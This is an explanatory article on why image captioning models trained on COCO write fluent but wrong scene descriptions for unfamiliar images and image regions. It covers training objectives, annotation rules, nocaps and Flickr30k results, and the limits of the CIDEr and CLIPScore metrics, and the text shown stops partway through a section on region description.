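# Why image captioning models trained on COCO misdescribe unfamiliar images and image regions

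## What does a captioning model learn from COCO?

An image captioning model takes the pixels of an image and writes a sentence describing it, one word at a time. Since 2015, much of the research has trained and compared such models on COCO Captions, a dataset of everyday photographs, each with about five sentences written by crowd workers. The models describe similar photographs well. But given a cartoon, an unfamiliar object or a patch cut from a larger photograph, a model trained only on COCO usually still writes a fluent sentence about an everyday scene, even when the image doesn't show one. Vision-language models, which learn from far larger collections of images and text and answer free-form requests, now do much of this captioning. The causes of this failure are still easier to study in COCO-only models, because their training data are small, public and well documented.

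### From pixels to a sentence

A captioning model has two main parts. The encoder turns the image into feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise what the image contains. The decoder is a language model that writes a sentence from those numbers.

*Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016) describes an early and influential version. Its encoder was an image-recognition network already trained to classify photographs. The decoder received the activity of the encoder's last hidden layer, a single vector for the entire picture, only once, before the first word. It then gave a probability to every word in its vocabulary, added one word to the sentence, updated its memory and repeated the step until it produced a special stop word. The vocabulary held only words that occur at least five times in the training captions, so the model could not name an object whose name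 was rarer than that, even if the encoder represented the object clearly.

Encoding a whole picture as one vector loses a lot of detail. *From Show to Tell* (Stefanini, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) traces how later encoders kept a separate vector for each grid cell or each detected object. With attention, a weighted average of these vectors whose weights change from word to word, the decoder can draw on different parts of the picture as it writes. This gives finer detail, but each training pair is still one whole photograph and one sentence about it.

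Maximum likelihood training adjusts the model so that the human-written captions get the highest possible probability. For an image I and a caption S made of the words S₁, S₂ and so on, the quantity to increase is

log p(S | I) = Σₜ log p(Sₜ | I, S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁)

added up over all the training pairs. In words: show the model a photograph and the first few words that a person wrote about it, look at the probability it gives to the person's next word, and nudge the parameters so that this probability rises. No term in the sum checks whether a sentence is true. Truth enters only because the annotators mostly wrote true things about the photographs in front of them.

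A trained model still needs a procedure for picking a sentence. Greedy search takes the most probable word at every step. Beam search keeps the N most probable partial sentences, extends each by one word, and cuts the list back to N. Suppose that after "a" the model gives "man" a probability of 0.5 and "close" 0.4. No word following "a man" gets more than 0.3, but "up" following "a close" gets 0.95. Greedy search picks "man", so its two words after "a" have a combined probability of at most 0.15. Beam search with N = 2 keeps both options and finds "close up", which has a probability of 0.38.

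Vinyals and colleagues began with a beam of 20 but later found that 3 worked best on COCO, although a wider beam should find better sentences if probable sentences are good ones. They concluded that either the model had overfitted or likelihood did not match human judgement. The model's top caption matched a training sentence word for word 80% of the time with the wider beam and 60% of the time with the narrower one. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016) also reports informally, without giving numbers, that beam search matters for test images very unlike the training images.

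### The photographs and the instructions

If most of a model's output repeats what annotators wrote, the images they saw and their employers' instructions matter a good deal.

In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) aimed to collect photographs of objects in their ordinary surroundings. Searching Flickr for "dog" tends to return pictures with the dog large and centred, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car" and had workers remove posed, single-object pictures. They chose 91 kinds of object that a four-year-old would recognise and released outlines for 80 of them. The 2017 training split has about 118,000 images covering those 80 classes, according to *nocaps* (Agrawal, Desai and colleagues, 2018), which introduces a test set of captioned photographs from outside COCO. Older papers mostly use the 2014 split, which has 82,783 training images and 413,915 captions.

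The 80 classes in COCO are only those with outlines, and the captions mention other things too. One sample caption in *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes a horse carrying a load of hay, and hay is not one of the 80. Nor are hats, windows or doors, although workers were free to write about them.

Not all COCO images are busy scenes. Agrawal and colleagues found that 20% contain only one object class. Lin and colleagues reported 10%, probably because they counted with the longer list of 91 classes, which leaves fewer images with only one. An image with one class can still show a crowd of people or a herd of zebras, so neither figure measures close-ups directly. But COCO does contain close-ups, and its annotators had a stock phrase for them, which appears in a caption that Vinyals and colleagues print from their model, "A close up of a sandwich on a plate."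 A complete lack of close-ups in the training data therefore can't explain bad captions on crops.

Chen and colleagues gave each worker a photograph, a text box and seven instructions. The first was to "describe all the important parts of the scene". Workers had to leave out unimportant details, what might have happened before or after, what a person might say, and proper names. They also had to avoid opening with "There is" and write at least eight words.

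COCO's captioning rules were written for images that show a scene, and they required a full sentence describing its important parts. They explicitly excluded unimportant details, such as a doorknob in the corner of a kitchen. No rule covered how to describe one part of an image on its own, or an image in which a person can't make anything out. The eight-word minimum is also long for a caption of something as plain as a patch of blue wall.

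*Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) measured how often captions omit objects that are in the photograph, using 73 kinds of object that have both outlines and caption words in COCO. The most frequently omitted kind appeared in captions only about half as often as in the photographs. For many kinds, most of the unmentioned objects were small or medium-sized. Captions omit prominent animals much less often. Chen and colleagues found that people reliably write "elephant" when a photograph contains one, but use adjectives like "bright" inconsistently.

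Some of this surely comes from ordinary human habit rather than the instructions. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) reports that captions for 500 densely labelled photographs from another dataset, Flickr8K, mention on average 2.7 of about 8 main objects. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the instructions in a controlled study, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*. They drew 100 photographs at random from COCO and had people caption the same photographs under different sets of instructions. Under COCO's instructions, 23 of the 100 captions included a count, 8 a spatial relation, 2 a negation and 2 a reference to time. Under instructions to include all four, the numbers were 39, 14, 52 and 44.

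A hundred captions per condition is a small sample, and Kamath and colleagues were studying reasoning words rather than small objects. Still, the text changed a great deal while the photographs stayed the same, so what a COCO caption says depends partly on what the workers thought they had to do. The same team estimates that real negations occur in about 0.1% of COCO's captions. This matters for unfamiliar inputs because a model that learns from these captions has almost no examples of a sentence reporting that something is missing.

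### Three things that can change

Distribution shift means that a model is used on data that follow a different pattern from its training data. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues write this as P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y) in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), where X is the input and Y is the desired output. In captioning, X is an image and Y is a good description of it, so an out-of-distribution input is an image, or part of one, of a kind that was absent or rare in training.

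Researchers do not classify the kinds of shift consistently. Most authors agree on covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right output for any given input does not. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures that has to work at night. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift, the appearance of new categories, as a separate axis. Tamang and colleagues use "semantic shift" for any change in the relation between input and output, including new categories. That definition works for a cat-and-dog classifier that is shown a fox, but for captioning it combines two problems with different remedies. It is therefore better to separate covariate shift, new categories, and other changes in the relation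 between input and output.

A captioning problem can differ from COCO in three ways. First, the images can change while the objects and the task stay the same. A cartoon of a dog on a sofa calls for much the same sentence as a photograph of one. Second, the objects can change. Agrawal and colleagues note that COCO-trained models can typically describe dogs, people and umbrellas, but not accordions or dolphins, so even an ordinary, well-lit photograph of an accordion can cause trouble. Third, what counts as a good description can change. If somebody wants a description of the grass behind a man with a frisbee in a COCO photograph, the sentence a COCO annotator would write is the wrong answer, even though everything in the picture is familiar. The experiment by Kamath and colleagues isolates this third kind of shift by using the same photographs with different instructions.

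Real tests usually mix the three. Vinyals and colleagues tested their COCO-trained model on SBU, a dataset of photographs captioned by the people who uploaded them. The model's BLEU-1 score (roughly, the share of its words that also occur in the human captions) was 16, against 28 for a model trained on SBU. SBU differs from COCO in its photographs, in the things they show, and in how people caption them, so we can't tell which of these differences caused the 12-point gap.

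### Regions, crops and masks

A region is any part of an image that someone wants described. A box, an outline, a mouse trace, or a set of patches can specify it. Patches are the small squares into which many recent encoders divide an image. *One Patch to Caption Them All* (2025) uses sets of patches, and its regions range from a single patch through scattered areas to the whole image.

People caption an image region by cropping it and feeding the crop to the model as if it were a complete picture, because this needs no change to the model. Cropping also removes all sign that the input is a fragment. In a design like that of Vinyals and colleagues, the encoder turns a crop of an elbow into a vector of the same length as the vector for a full street scene, and the decoder generates a caption from it in the same way.

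A mask is a map of which pixels belong to the region. It can be used to blank out every pixel outside the region, which leaves the model with an odd-looking image, or it can be given to the model as an extra input that marks the region while all the pixels remain visible. The second use works only if the model has learned what the mask is for. The model in *Describe Anything* (2025) receives the full image with its mask, plus a crop around the region with the matching part of the mask. The crop is deliberately larger than the region. If the width and height of the box around the region are tripled, the crop covers up to nine times the box's original area.

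COCO's 2014 training and validation images have about 886,000 object outlines (masks), each labeled with a class name such as "dog". But the captions describe whole photographs, so a model trained on the captions alone is never trained on a region paired with its description.

A caption for an image region can be irrelevant in two ways. For example, the model of Vinyals and colleagues captioned a COCO photograph "A man throwing a frisbee in a park". Suppose a model gives that same caption when asked to describe only a patch of lawn in one corner. If it received just a crop of the lawn, the caption is false because the crop shows no man or frisbee, and the model has added content that did not come from the image. If it received the full photograph with a mask marking the lawn, the caption is true of the photograph but describes the wrong thing, because the model failed to use the mask. Checking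 the caption against a list of the objects in the full photograph would not detect either error.

### Scoring a caption with CIDEr

Most of the experiments on COCO-trained models report CIDEr, which scores how much a caption shares informative word sequences with human captions of the same image. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed it to measure how closely a sentence matches what most people would write. They distinguished this from which sentence people like best.

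The calculation breaks every sentence into sequences of one to four words. Each sequence ω gets a weight:

weight(ω) = (share of ω among the sentence's sequences) × log(number of images / number of images with ω in a human caption)

The logarithm gives rarer sequences more weight and gives zero weight to a word that occurs in the captions of every image. The weights for one sequence length form a vector. CIDErₙ, the score for sequences of n words, is the average cosine similarity between the candidate caption's vector and the vector of each human caption. The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if the captions share no sequences of that length. CIDEr is the mean of CIDEr₁ to CIDEr₄.

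Suppose a dataset has 100 images, and captions for one of them are scored on single words only, against the human caption "a dog on a skateboard". The word "a" occurs in the captions of all 100 images, "on" in 50, "dog" and "cat" in 10 each, "bench" in 5 and "skateboard" in 2. With natural logarithms, the rarity factors are 0 for "a", 0.69 for "on", 2.30 for "dog" and "cat", 3.00 for "bench" and 3.91 for "skateboard". The caption "a dog on a bench" then scores 0.33, and "a cat on a skateboard" scores 0.75. Each has one wrong noun, but "skateboard" is rarer than "dog", so getting it right raises the score more. The bench caption does better on longer sequences, because it shares "a dog on a" with the human caption.

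COCO's evaluation server uses CIDEr-D, a variant of CIDEr that penalises differences in length, limits the credit for repeated words and multiplies the result by 10. Many papers multiply by another 100, so 1.16 and 116 are the same score. The maximum on the first scale is 10, but human captions score far below that because two people who look at the same photograph seldom choose the same unusual phrases. Chen and colleagues scored one human caption per test image against five others and got 0.854.

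Early models already scored higher than human captions. On the COCO development set used by Vinyals and colleagues, human captions score 85.4, random captions 5.1, the group's first model 85.5 and its tuned model 99.8. But when people graded the first model's captions for 1,000 COCO test images from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (free of errors), the average was 2.72. Human captions averaged 3.89 under the same protocol, though on photographs from Flickr8K.

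The formula also doesn't use the image. It compares text with text, so the score depends on which human sentences serve as the reference. The frisbee sentence scores very well against captions of the whole photograph, even if the model was asked to describe the lawn.

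## How much worse are captions on photographs from outside COCO?

Captions get much worse when the objects in a photograph are new to the model. How much worse is harder to measure, because CIDEr scores also fall when people describe the test photographs in different words or for a different purpose. The nocaps ("novel object captioning at scale") test comes closest to changing only the objects.

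### A test of unfamiliar objects

The nocaps dataset has 15,100 photographs, 4,500 for validation and 10,600 for testing. They come from Open Images, a collection of about 1.9 million photographs with boxes drawn around objects of 600 classes. Crowd workers wrote 166,100 captions, 11 for each nocaps photograph. Ten serve as references, and the eleventh, picked at random, is scored against them to give a human score to compare with a model's. The rules allow models to train on COCO's captions and on the boxes and labels in Open Images, but not on any other human-written image captions.

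Agrawal and colleagues sorted the test photographs by the classes of object they contain. They matched COCO's 80 classes to their Open Images counterparts and added 39 others, such as tables and trees, that COCO's training captions mention more than 1,000 times. They called these 119 classes in-domain and another 394, which COCO's captions rarely or never mention, out-of-domain. The 1,311 in-domain photographs contain only in-domain classes, and the 1,883 out-of-domain photographs contain none of them. The other 7,406 contain both and are called near-domain. A man sitting on a camel is near-domain, because COCO's captions cover men but hardly ever camels. An army tank at a petrol station is out-of-domain.

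The workers used nearly the same interface as COCO's, so the style of the captions should be similar. But in a pilot study, workers sometimes failed to recognise the rarer objects, and one mistook a red panda for a brown rodent. Agrawal and colleagues therefore showed all the workers a list of the object classes in each photograph and told them they didn't have to mention every class. The captions became more accurate, but they probably also contain more exact class names than people would write unaided.

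The choice of photographs also limits the test. Agrawal and colleagues removed photographs with only one object class and favoured those with many, so a nocaps photograph contains 4.0 classes on average, against 2.9 in COCO. Nocaps therefore tests models on unfamiliar objects in fairly busy scenes. It gives little evidence about close-ups or nearly empty pictures, and none about the cartoons and corrupted images that researchers have used to study models' confidence.

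### What the COCO-only model scored

The main baseline is UpDown, whose decoder attends to feature vectors for separate regions of the photograph. It was trained by maximum likelihood on captions from COCO alone. Its encoder, however, is a detector trained on another dataset, Visual Genome, to recognise many objects and attributes, so "COCO-only" refers only to the captions the model learned from.

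These are the CIDEr scores on the nocaps test set:

| Source of captions | In-domain | Near-domain | Out-of-domain | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown, COCO only | 74.3 | 56.9 | 30.1 | 54.3 |
| UpDown with constrained beam search | 76.0 | 74.2 | 66.7 | 73.1 |
| Neural Baby Talk | 60.9 | 53.2 | 48.7 | 53.4 |
| Neural Baby Talk with constrained beam search | 63.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 61.5 |
| People | 80.6 | 84.6 | 91.6 | 85.3 |

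All the models except the first use an object detector trained on Open Images. Neural Baby Talk writes a sentence with gaps and fills them with words from the detector.

The COCO-only model's score falls from 92% of the human score on in-domain photographs to 33% on out-of-domain photographs. Part of this drop comes from a rise in the human score, probably because CIDEr gives more weight to rare words like "dolphin" and "tank", which the workers had just read in a list. The 33% therefore doesn't mean that the model writes a third as many correct captions as humans do.

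Agrawal and colleagues warn against comparing UpDown's score of 116.2 on COCO's validation photographs with its score of 30 on out-of-domain nocaps photographs, because the datasets have different numbers of references and different word statistics, which changes the scale. Human captions allow a rough comparison. They score 31 points below UpDown on COCO, but 6 points above it on in-domain nocaps photographs. So the model does worse relative to people even when COCO's captions cover every labelled object. The busier scenes and the workers' word lists may both contribute, but these scores aren't enough to separate their effects.

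Captions can also get low scores for different kinds of mistakes. For a photograph of a dolphin's fin above the water, UpDown produced "A bird on the ocean in the ocean." For a man in a red hat holding a shotgun in the air, it produced "A man in a red shirt holding a baseball bat." The first caption is wrong about the main subject. The second is right about the man but wrong about the gun, so whether it counts as irrelevant depends on what the reader wanted to know.

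### Supplying the missing word

Constrained beam search forces chosen words into a caption. The detector proposes objects. A filter then removes duplicates and 39 classes that are either parts of things, like human eyes, or words people seldom use in captions, like "mammal". The three most confident detections that remain become the required words. The search tracks which required words each partial sentence contains and picks the most probable caption that includes at least two of them. Without the filter, the best system's overall validation score fell by about 8 points.

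Agrawal and colleagues added the components one at a time and tested them on the validation set. On its out-of-domain photographs, the COCO-only model scored 31.3. Constrained beam search raised this to 66.4, and adding ELMo, a language model trained on other text, raised it to 71.7. Replacing the detector's object labels with the true ones raised the score to 86.7, compared with 95.7 for people. Supplying the detector's labels closed more than half of the 64-point gap between the COCO-only model and people without any new training captions, and using the true labels closed much of the rest.

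This suggests that the decoder can write a passable sentence about a dolphin once something else supplies the word. Word representations learned from COCO's captions worked as well as ELMo's on in-domain and near-domain photographs, which also suggests this. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that even a few appearances of an object's name in COCO are enough to learn how to use the word in a sentence, but not to learn what the object looks like.

 

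The CIDEr gain probably overstates the improvement, though, because a forced word raises the score even when the sentence makes no sense. With constrained beam search, the man with the shotgun became a man "holding a baseball rifle", and one version of the dolphin caption, written with the true labels, began "A whale dolphin swimming in the ocean". SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in the references, rose only from 8.1 to 9.7 on the out-of-domain test photographs, where people score 14.2. That closes about a quarter of the gap to people, while CIDEr's rise from 30.1 to 66.7 closes about 60% of it. The method also lowered UpDown's CIDEr on COCO photographs from 116.2 to 97.7. Models with much broader training data have since scored far higher on nocaps.

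### From COCO to Flickr30k

A score on a new dataset means more if there is a model trained on that dataset to compare it with. A 2021 survey of captioning methods provides this comparison for Flickr30k, which has about 31,000 photographs of everyday activities and events, each with five captions. Its subjects are much closer to COCO's than the out-of-domain part of nocaps is. The survey lists these CIDEr scores for four designs:

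| Design | Trained and tested on COCO | Trained on COCO, tested on Flickr30k | Trained and tested on Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show and Tell | 97.2 | 22.8 | 41.7 |
| Show, Attend and Tell | 104.6 | 29.4 | 49.1 |
| Up-Down | 122.7 | 42.6 | 63.3 |
| M² Transformer | 131.2 | 47.4 | 68.4 |

The COCO-trained models score 74 to 84 points lower on Flickr30k than on COCO. Training the same designs on Flickr30k recovers only 19 to 21 of those points. Some of the remaining gap must come from the difference in scoring scale between the two datasets, and some from Flickr30k's smaller training set, which is about a quarter the size of COCO's. The Flickr30k-trained models would probably do better with a training set as large as COCO's, so the 19 to 21 points may understate how much the COCO-trained models lose by training on COCO instead.

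The gap is also similar across models. When trained on Flickr30k, the M² Transformer scores about twice as high on that dataset as Show and Tell, but both models score about 20 points lower when trained on COCO instead. Better designs improved captions on both datasets but did not remove the drop from switching between them.

### Four harder tests

Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization*, tested a COCO-trained model on four other datasets with no further training. Their method, DiCO, starts from a captioning model trained by maximum likelihood. The model generates five captions for each COCO photograph, and an automatic scorer picks the best. Training then makes that caption more probable relative to the other four, while a penalty keeps the model close to the original.

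The scorer, PAC-S, and the captioning model's encoder both derive from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from 400 million pairs collected from the web. DiCO therefore relies heavily on data from outside COCO, and its results can't be generalized to every model that learned captioning from COCO.

The table gives results for the version that uses RN50, the smallest CLIP encoder in the study. CLIPScore measures how well a caption matches the image itself.

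| Test set | Contents | CIDEr | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Everyday photographs | 79.8 | 0.797 |
| nocaps | Photographs with many unfamiliar objects | 64.6 | 0.733 |
| TextCaps | Images containing text that the caption should include | 30.8 | 0.696 |
| VizWiz | Photographs taken by blind people | 29.3 | 0.680 |
| CC3M | Web images with descriptions taken from web pages | 21.4 | 0.690 |

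These datasets differ from COCO in more than the objects they show. VizWiz photographs are often blurred or badly framed, and many of them show something the photographer wanted read out. In TextCaps, "a bottle on a table" can be true but inadequate because it leaves out the name on the label, which is what the caption should report. CC3M uses alt-text, the descriptions that web pages attach to images, and has only one reference per image.

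A larger CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14, raised CIDEr by 11 points on VizWiz, to 40.6, but by only 3 on TextCaps, to 33.7. Better vision seems to help much more with poor photographs than with images whose reference captions require reading text, a skill that COCO's captions do little to teach.

### When the wording changes

The low score on CC3M may reflect differences in style more than mistakes. Suppose a web page shows a beach with the alt-text "perfect spot for a summer holiday". A model that writes "a beach with chairs and umbrellas" has described the picture correctly, but it gets a CIDEr score near zero because its caption shares almost no words with the reference. The problem also occurs outside web data. *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of one photograph with several valid captions that share no content words.

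DiCO's results on COCO show how much wording can affect CIDEr. With the ViT-L/14 encoder, the model scored 126.6 CIDEr after maximum likelihood training and 89.1 after the second stage, a loss of 37.5 points on the same familiar photographs. Its CLIPScore rose from 0.758 to 0.812. The captions had moved away from the annotators' phrasing but, if CLIPScore is accurate, matched the photographs more closely.

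People's choices support this reading. Moratelli and colleagues showed people pairs of captions for 1,000 COCO test photographs and asked which was more helpful to someone who can't see the image, and which was more correct. BLIP-2, a much larger vision-language model, nearly tied with DiCO, winning 49.1% of their comparisons on helpfulness and 48.6% on correctness, even though its CIDEr of 145.8 is 57 points higher. SmallCap, whose CIDEr of 119.7 is also higher than DiCO's, won only 27.8% and 36.1%.

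The CIDEr score falls by 43 points from nocaps to CC3M. On COCO photographs, at least, captions of equal quality can differ by that much. The CC3M captions may still be worse, since the images are also less familiar, but the CIDEr scores alone aren't enough to determine whether they are.

### Comparing the caption with the image

CLIPScore avoids the problem of reference style by leaving out the references. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used CLIP to turn the image into one vector, v, and the caption into another, c. The score is

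CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

where the cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. In practice, the cosines ranged from about 0 to 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads the scores over roughly 0 to 1. DiCO's 0.733 on nocaps corresponds to an average cosine of 0.293, and its 0.680 on VizWiz to 0.272.

Between those two datasets, CIDEr falls by 55% and CLIPScore by 7%. The two percentages aren't comparable, because small differences in CLIPScore can be meaningful, so the smaller drop doesn't show that the captions stay nearly as relevant. On COCO, Show and Tell has a CLIPScore of 0.697 and VinVL, a far stronger model, has 0.766. The drop of 0.053 from nocaps to VizWiz is about three quarters of the difference between those models.

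The drop in scores doesn't have to mean that the captions are worse, either. In *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) changed images in ways that shouldn't affect how well a simple caption fits. Turning an image upside down raised scores on CLIPScore and four similar metrics by about 6–8%, and moving the main object from the top left to the bottom right raised them by about 7–9%. People who compared 480 pairs of original and altered examples, including some with altered captions, judged the two versions equally good in 96.6% of cases. Scores also varied with the size and category of the object. Scores on two datasets with different kinds of photographs could therefore differ by 7% even if every caption were equally accurate.

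The Flickr30k comparison is more informative because both sets of models caption the same photographs. In all four designs, the model trained on COCO has a lower CLIPScore than the one trained on Flickr30k. For example, Show and Tell scores 0.604 when trained on COCO and 0.658 when trained on Flickr30k, and the M² Transformer scores 0.680 and 0.724. None of these models learned from CLIP. So part of the COCO-trained models' 20-point loss in CIDEr probably comes from captions that fit the photographs less well, not just from unfamiliar phrasing.

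How far to trust CLIPScore depends on the kind of mistake. Hessel and colleagues tested it on pairs of COCO captions, one correct and the other with a noun phrase replaced by a plausible wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIPScore rated the correct caption higher in 87.2% of pairs. CIDEr did so in 82.5% with one reference caption and 90.6% with four, so it can detect a wrong noun slightly better than CLIPScore when it has good references. On alt-text from Twitter, where good references were lacking, CLIPScore agreed with expert ratings much better than any reference-based score.

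According to *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (2024), CLIPScore can be very high when a caption gets one striking term right, such as "zebra", even if it also contains an obvious error, such as "cookie" instead of "child". In the examples in *Evaluating Image Caption via Cycle-consistent Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), CLIPScore detected completely irrelevant captions for photograph-like images but confused numbers and positions. It may therefore be better at detecting captions that describe the wrong scene than captions that are only partly wrong.

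Training can also raise a model's CLIPScore without improving its captions. When Moratelli and colleagues used reinforcement learning to maximise CLIPScore directly, the ViT-L/14 model reached 0.865 on COCO, higher than DiCO, but its CIDEr was 1.1 and a grammar classifier accepted only 2.6% of its captions. DiCO avoided this collapse, but it was still trained with a CLIP-based scorer, PAC-S. *L-CLIPScore* (2025) cautions that such metrics can't properly assess a captioning model trained with the same embeddings (the vectors that the metric compares). PAC-S adjusts CLIP's embeddings, so the overlap isn't exact, but DiCO's CLIPScores may be somewhat inflated on every dataset.

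### Asking people, or asking questions

Human ratings are the obvious way to find out how many captions are irrelevant, and they can also be used to check how far to trust automatic scores. Berger and colleagues measured how well metrics agree with several collections of human ratings, using a rank correlation in which 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. On Composite, which has photographs from COCO and two Flickr datasets, CLIPScore reached 53.8 and CIDEr 37.5. On Polaris, which has photographs from COCO and nocaps, CLIPScore reached 51.5 and CIDEr 52.1. Replacing CIDEr with CLIPScore therefore doesn't reliably improve agreement with human ratings.

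The difference was much larger on a dataset in which people had corrected captions written by models. CLIPScore gave the corrected version a higher score than the original in 80.8% of pairs. CIDEr did so in 54.3%, just above the 50% expected by chance. The two captions often share most of their wording, and CIDEr is not sensitive enough to the words that were corrected.

Researchers now ask people to judge captions less often. Every captioning paper from 2010 to 2014 in Berger and colleagues' sample included human evaluation, but only 94 of all 314 papers did. Of those 94 papers, 19 reported statistical significance and 6 reported how well the annotators agreed. Agrawal and colleagues relied on automatic metrics for nocaps, and the human study of DiCO used only COCO photographs, so neither provides a count of irrelevant captions on unfamiliar images.

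A newer approach checks captions one fact at a time. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CapProbe*, prepared 25,650 multiple-choice questions about 346 images, an average of 74 per image. A language model answers them after reading only the caption. If the caption doesn't contain the answer, the language model can choose "not mentioned". This makes it possible to separate two quantities:

overall accuracy = coverage × effective accuracy

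Coverage is the share of questions the language model answers, and effective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct.

Someone who relied on the caption "A bird on the ocean in the ocean" for the dolphin photograph would be right about the setting but wrong about the animal. "An animal in the water" wouldn't tell them the species. The bottle caption for a TextCaps image would be accurate but wouldn't tell them the brand. All three captions can get low CIDEr scores, but only the first names something that isn't in the image.

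Huang and colleagues tested 13 vision-language models and found that they differed mostly in how much they left out. Coverage ranged from 36.4% for GPT-4o to 73.7% for Gemini-3.1-Pro, while effective accuracy stayed between 92.7% and 94.5%. Gemini's more complete captions also led to more wrong answers, on about 5% of all questions compared with about 2% for GPT-4o's.

The split is approximate, because a wrong answer can come from the language model that reads the caption, and a lucky guess can hide an error. Gemini also helped to describe the image regions and write the questions, which may have favoured its own captions. None of the 13 models learned to caption from COCO alone. For a model that did, effective accuracy would be more informative, because a ten-word COCO-style caption would leave most of the 74 questions unanswered however accurate it was. On VizWiz or CC3M, effective accuracy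 could help to show how much of the low CIDEr comes from false statements and how much from brevity or style.

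## Why does the training objective produce a scene description for any input?

Maximum likelihood training explains why captions of unfamiliar photographs stay fluent but get low scores. It raises the probability of the captions annotators wrote for COCO's photographs and doesn't directly constrain the captions for any other image. The model still has to produce a sentence for every image, and nearly all the sentences it has learned describe everyday scenes.

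### An average over COCO's photographs

Dividing the sum of log probabilities by N, the number of training pairs, turns it into an average without changing which parameters are best:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ log p(Sᵢ | Iᵢ; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and Iᵢ and Sᵢ for the image and caption in the i-th pair.

For a single photograph, the model scores best when its probabilities match the mix of captions that annotators write. Suppose 60% of them would write "a dog sits on a sofa" and 40% "a puppy rests on a couch". A model that gives these captions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets an average log probability of −0.67, while one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 gets a lower score, −0.98. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best possible model would reproduce the annotators' mix for every image that could turn up in COCO.

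An image that could never appear in COCO has no term in the average, so the caption a model gives it does not affect J. Two models that agree on all COCO-like photographs get the same J even if one describes cartoons perfectly and the other captions every cartoon "a man riding a wave on a surfboard". *A Baseline for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples in Image Captioning* (Shalev, Shalev and Keshet, 2022) likewise explains that training raises the probability of captions for images from the training distribution, so it offers no guarantee about other images.

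In practice the captions for cartoons aren't arbitrary, because the network processes cartoons with the same parameters it uses for photographs. The captions depend on how the network extrapolates. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of networks trained on eight datasets of images or text. As the inputs became less like the training data, for example noisy photographs and sketches, the predictions tended to drift towards the "optimal constant solution", which is the best single prediction for a network that ignores its input. For a classifier, this prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels.

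The group also looked for a mechanism. In the later layers, unfamiliar inputs produced smaller feature vectors than familiar ones. The output therefore depended mostly on the bias terms, which are constants that the network adds whatever the input is, and their combined effect was close to the optimal constant solution. There were exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to fool a network.

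For a captioning model, the optimal constant solution would be to give each sentence a probability equal to its frequency among COCO's captions, whatever the image. A model that drifted fully to this solution would give every unfamiliar image the same stock caption. But Kang, Setlur and colleagues tested classifiers and models that predict numbers, so this is only a hypothesis for captioning. The nocaps examples suggest that any drift is often partial. For example, UpDown's caption for the dolphin's fin named the wrong animal but correctly mentioned the ocean.

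### Every image gets a sentence

At each step, the decoder gives every word a positive probability, and these probabilities add up to one. If the model always stops eventually, the probabilities of all finished sentences also add up to one, whether the image is random noise or a photograph of a dog. Lowering the probability of one sentence for a noise image therefore raises the total probability of the others. The search returns a sentence even if the best one it finds is very improbable.

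A caption could be a refusal, such as "I cannot tell what this picture shows". But COCO's instructions gave workers no way to decline a photograph. Since refusals are almost absent from the captions, the model learns to give them almost no probability on COCO's photographs. If it extrapolates towards COCO's usual mix of captions on other images, it would give refusals almost no probability there too.

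Other datasets did collect refusals. *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (Gurari, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes collecting five captions for each of 39,181 VizWiz photographs. Workers could press a button that filled in the sentence "Quality issues are too severe to recognize visual content." At least one worker used it on 31.5% of the photographs, and all five did on 2.2%. These refusals made up about one caption in eight. Gurari and colleagues removed them from both training and evaluation so that models would focus on writing new descriptions. A model trained on the remaining captions therefore had no refusals to learn from, and refusing would not have raised its evaluation score.

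An experiment on text shows that keeping such sentences in the training data can change how a model responds to unfamiliar inputs. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained three versions of the language model Llama 2 7B to answer trivia questions. The first was trained on the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that reply more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third had the same number of "I don't know" labels, but they were assigned regardless of familiarity, and its replies didn't depend on how familiar the test question was.

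All three versions learned by imitating the target answers, so this kind of training can produce a model that abstains. The versions behaved differently because the difficult examples had different labels. A model learns to reproduce whatever people wrote about inputs it can't make sense of, and COCO's annotators wrote scene descriptions for every image. Keeping the VizWiz refusals might have taught a captioning model to decline blurred photographs. Whether it would also decline a sharp cartoon would depend on how it extrapolated from those photographs.

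### A sentence about the whole photograph

Even on familiar photographs, the model estimates only p(S | I), the probability that an annotator who saw the complete photograph I and had COCO's instructions would write caption S. Describing a region R requires p(S | I, R), the probability that a person would write S about that region, but the training objective J doesn't include R.

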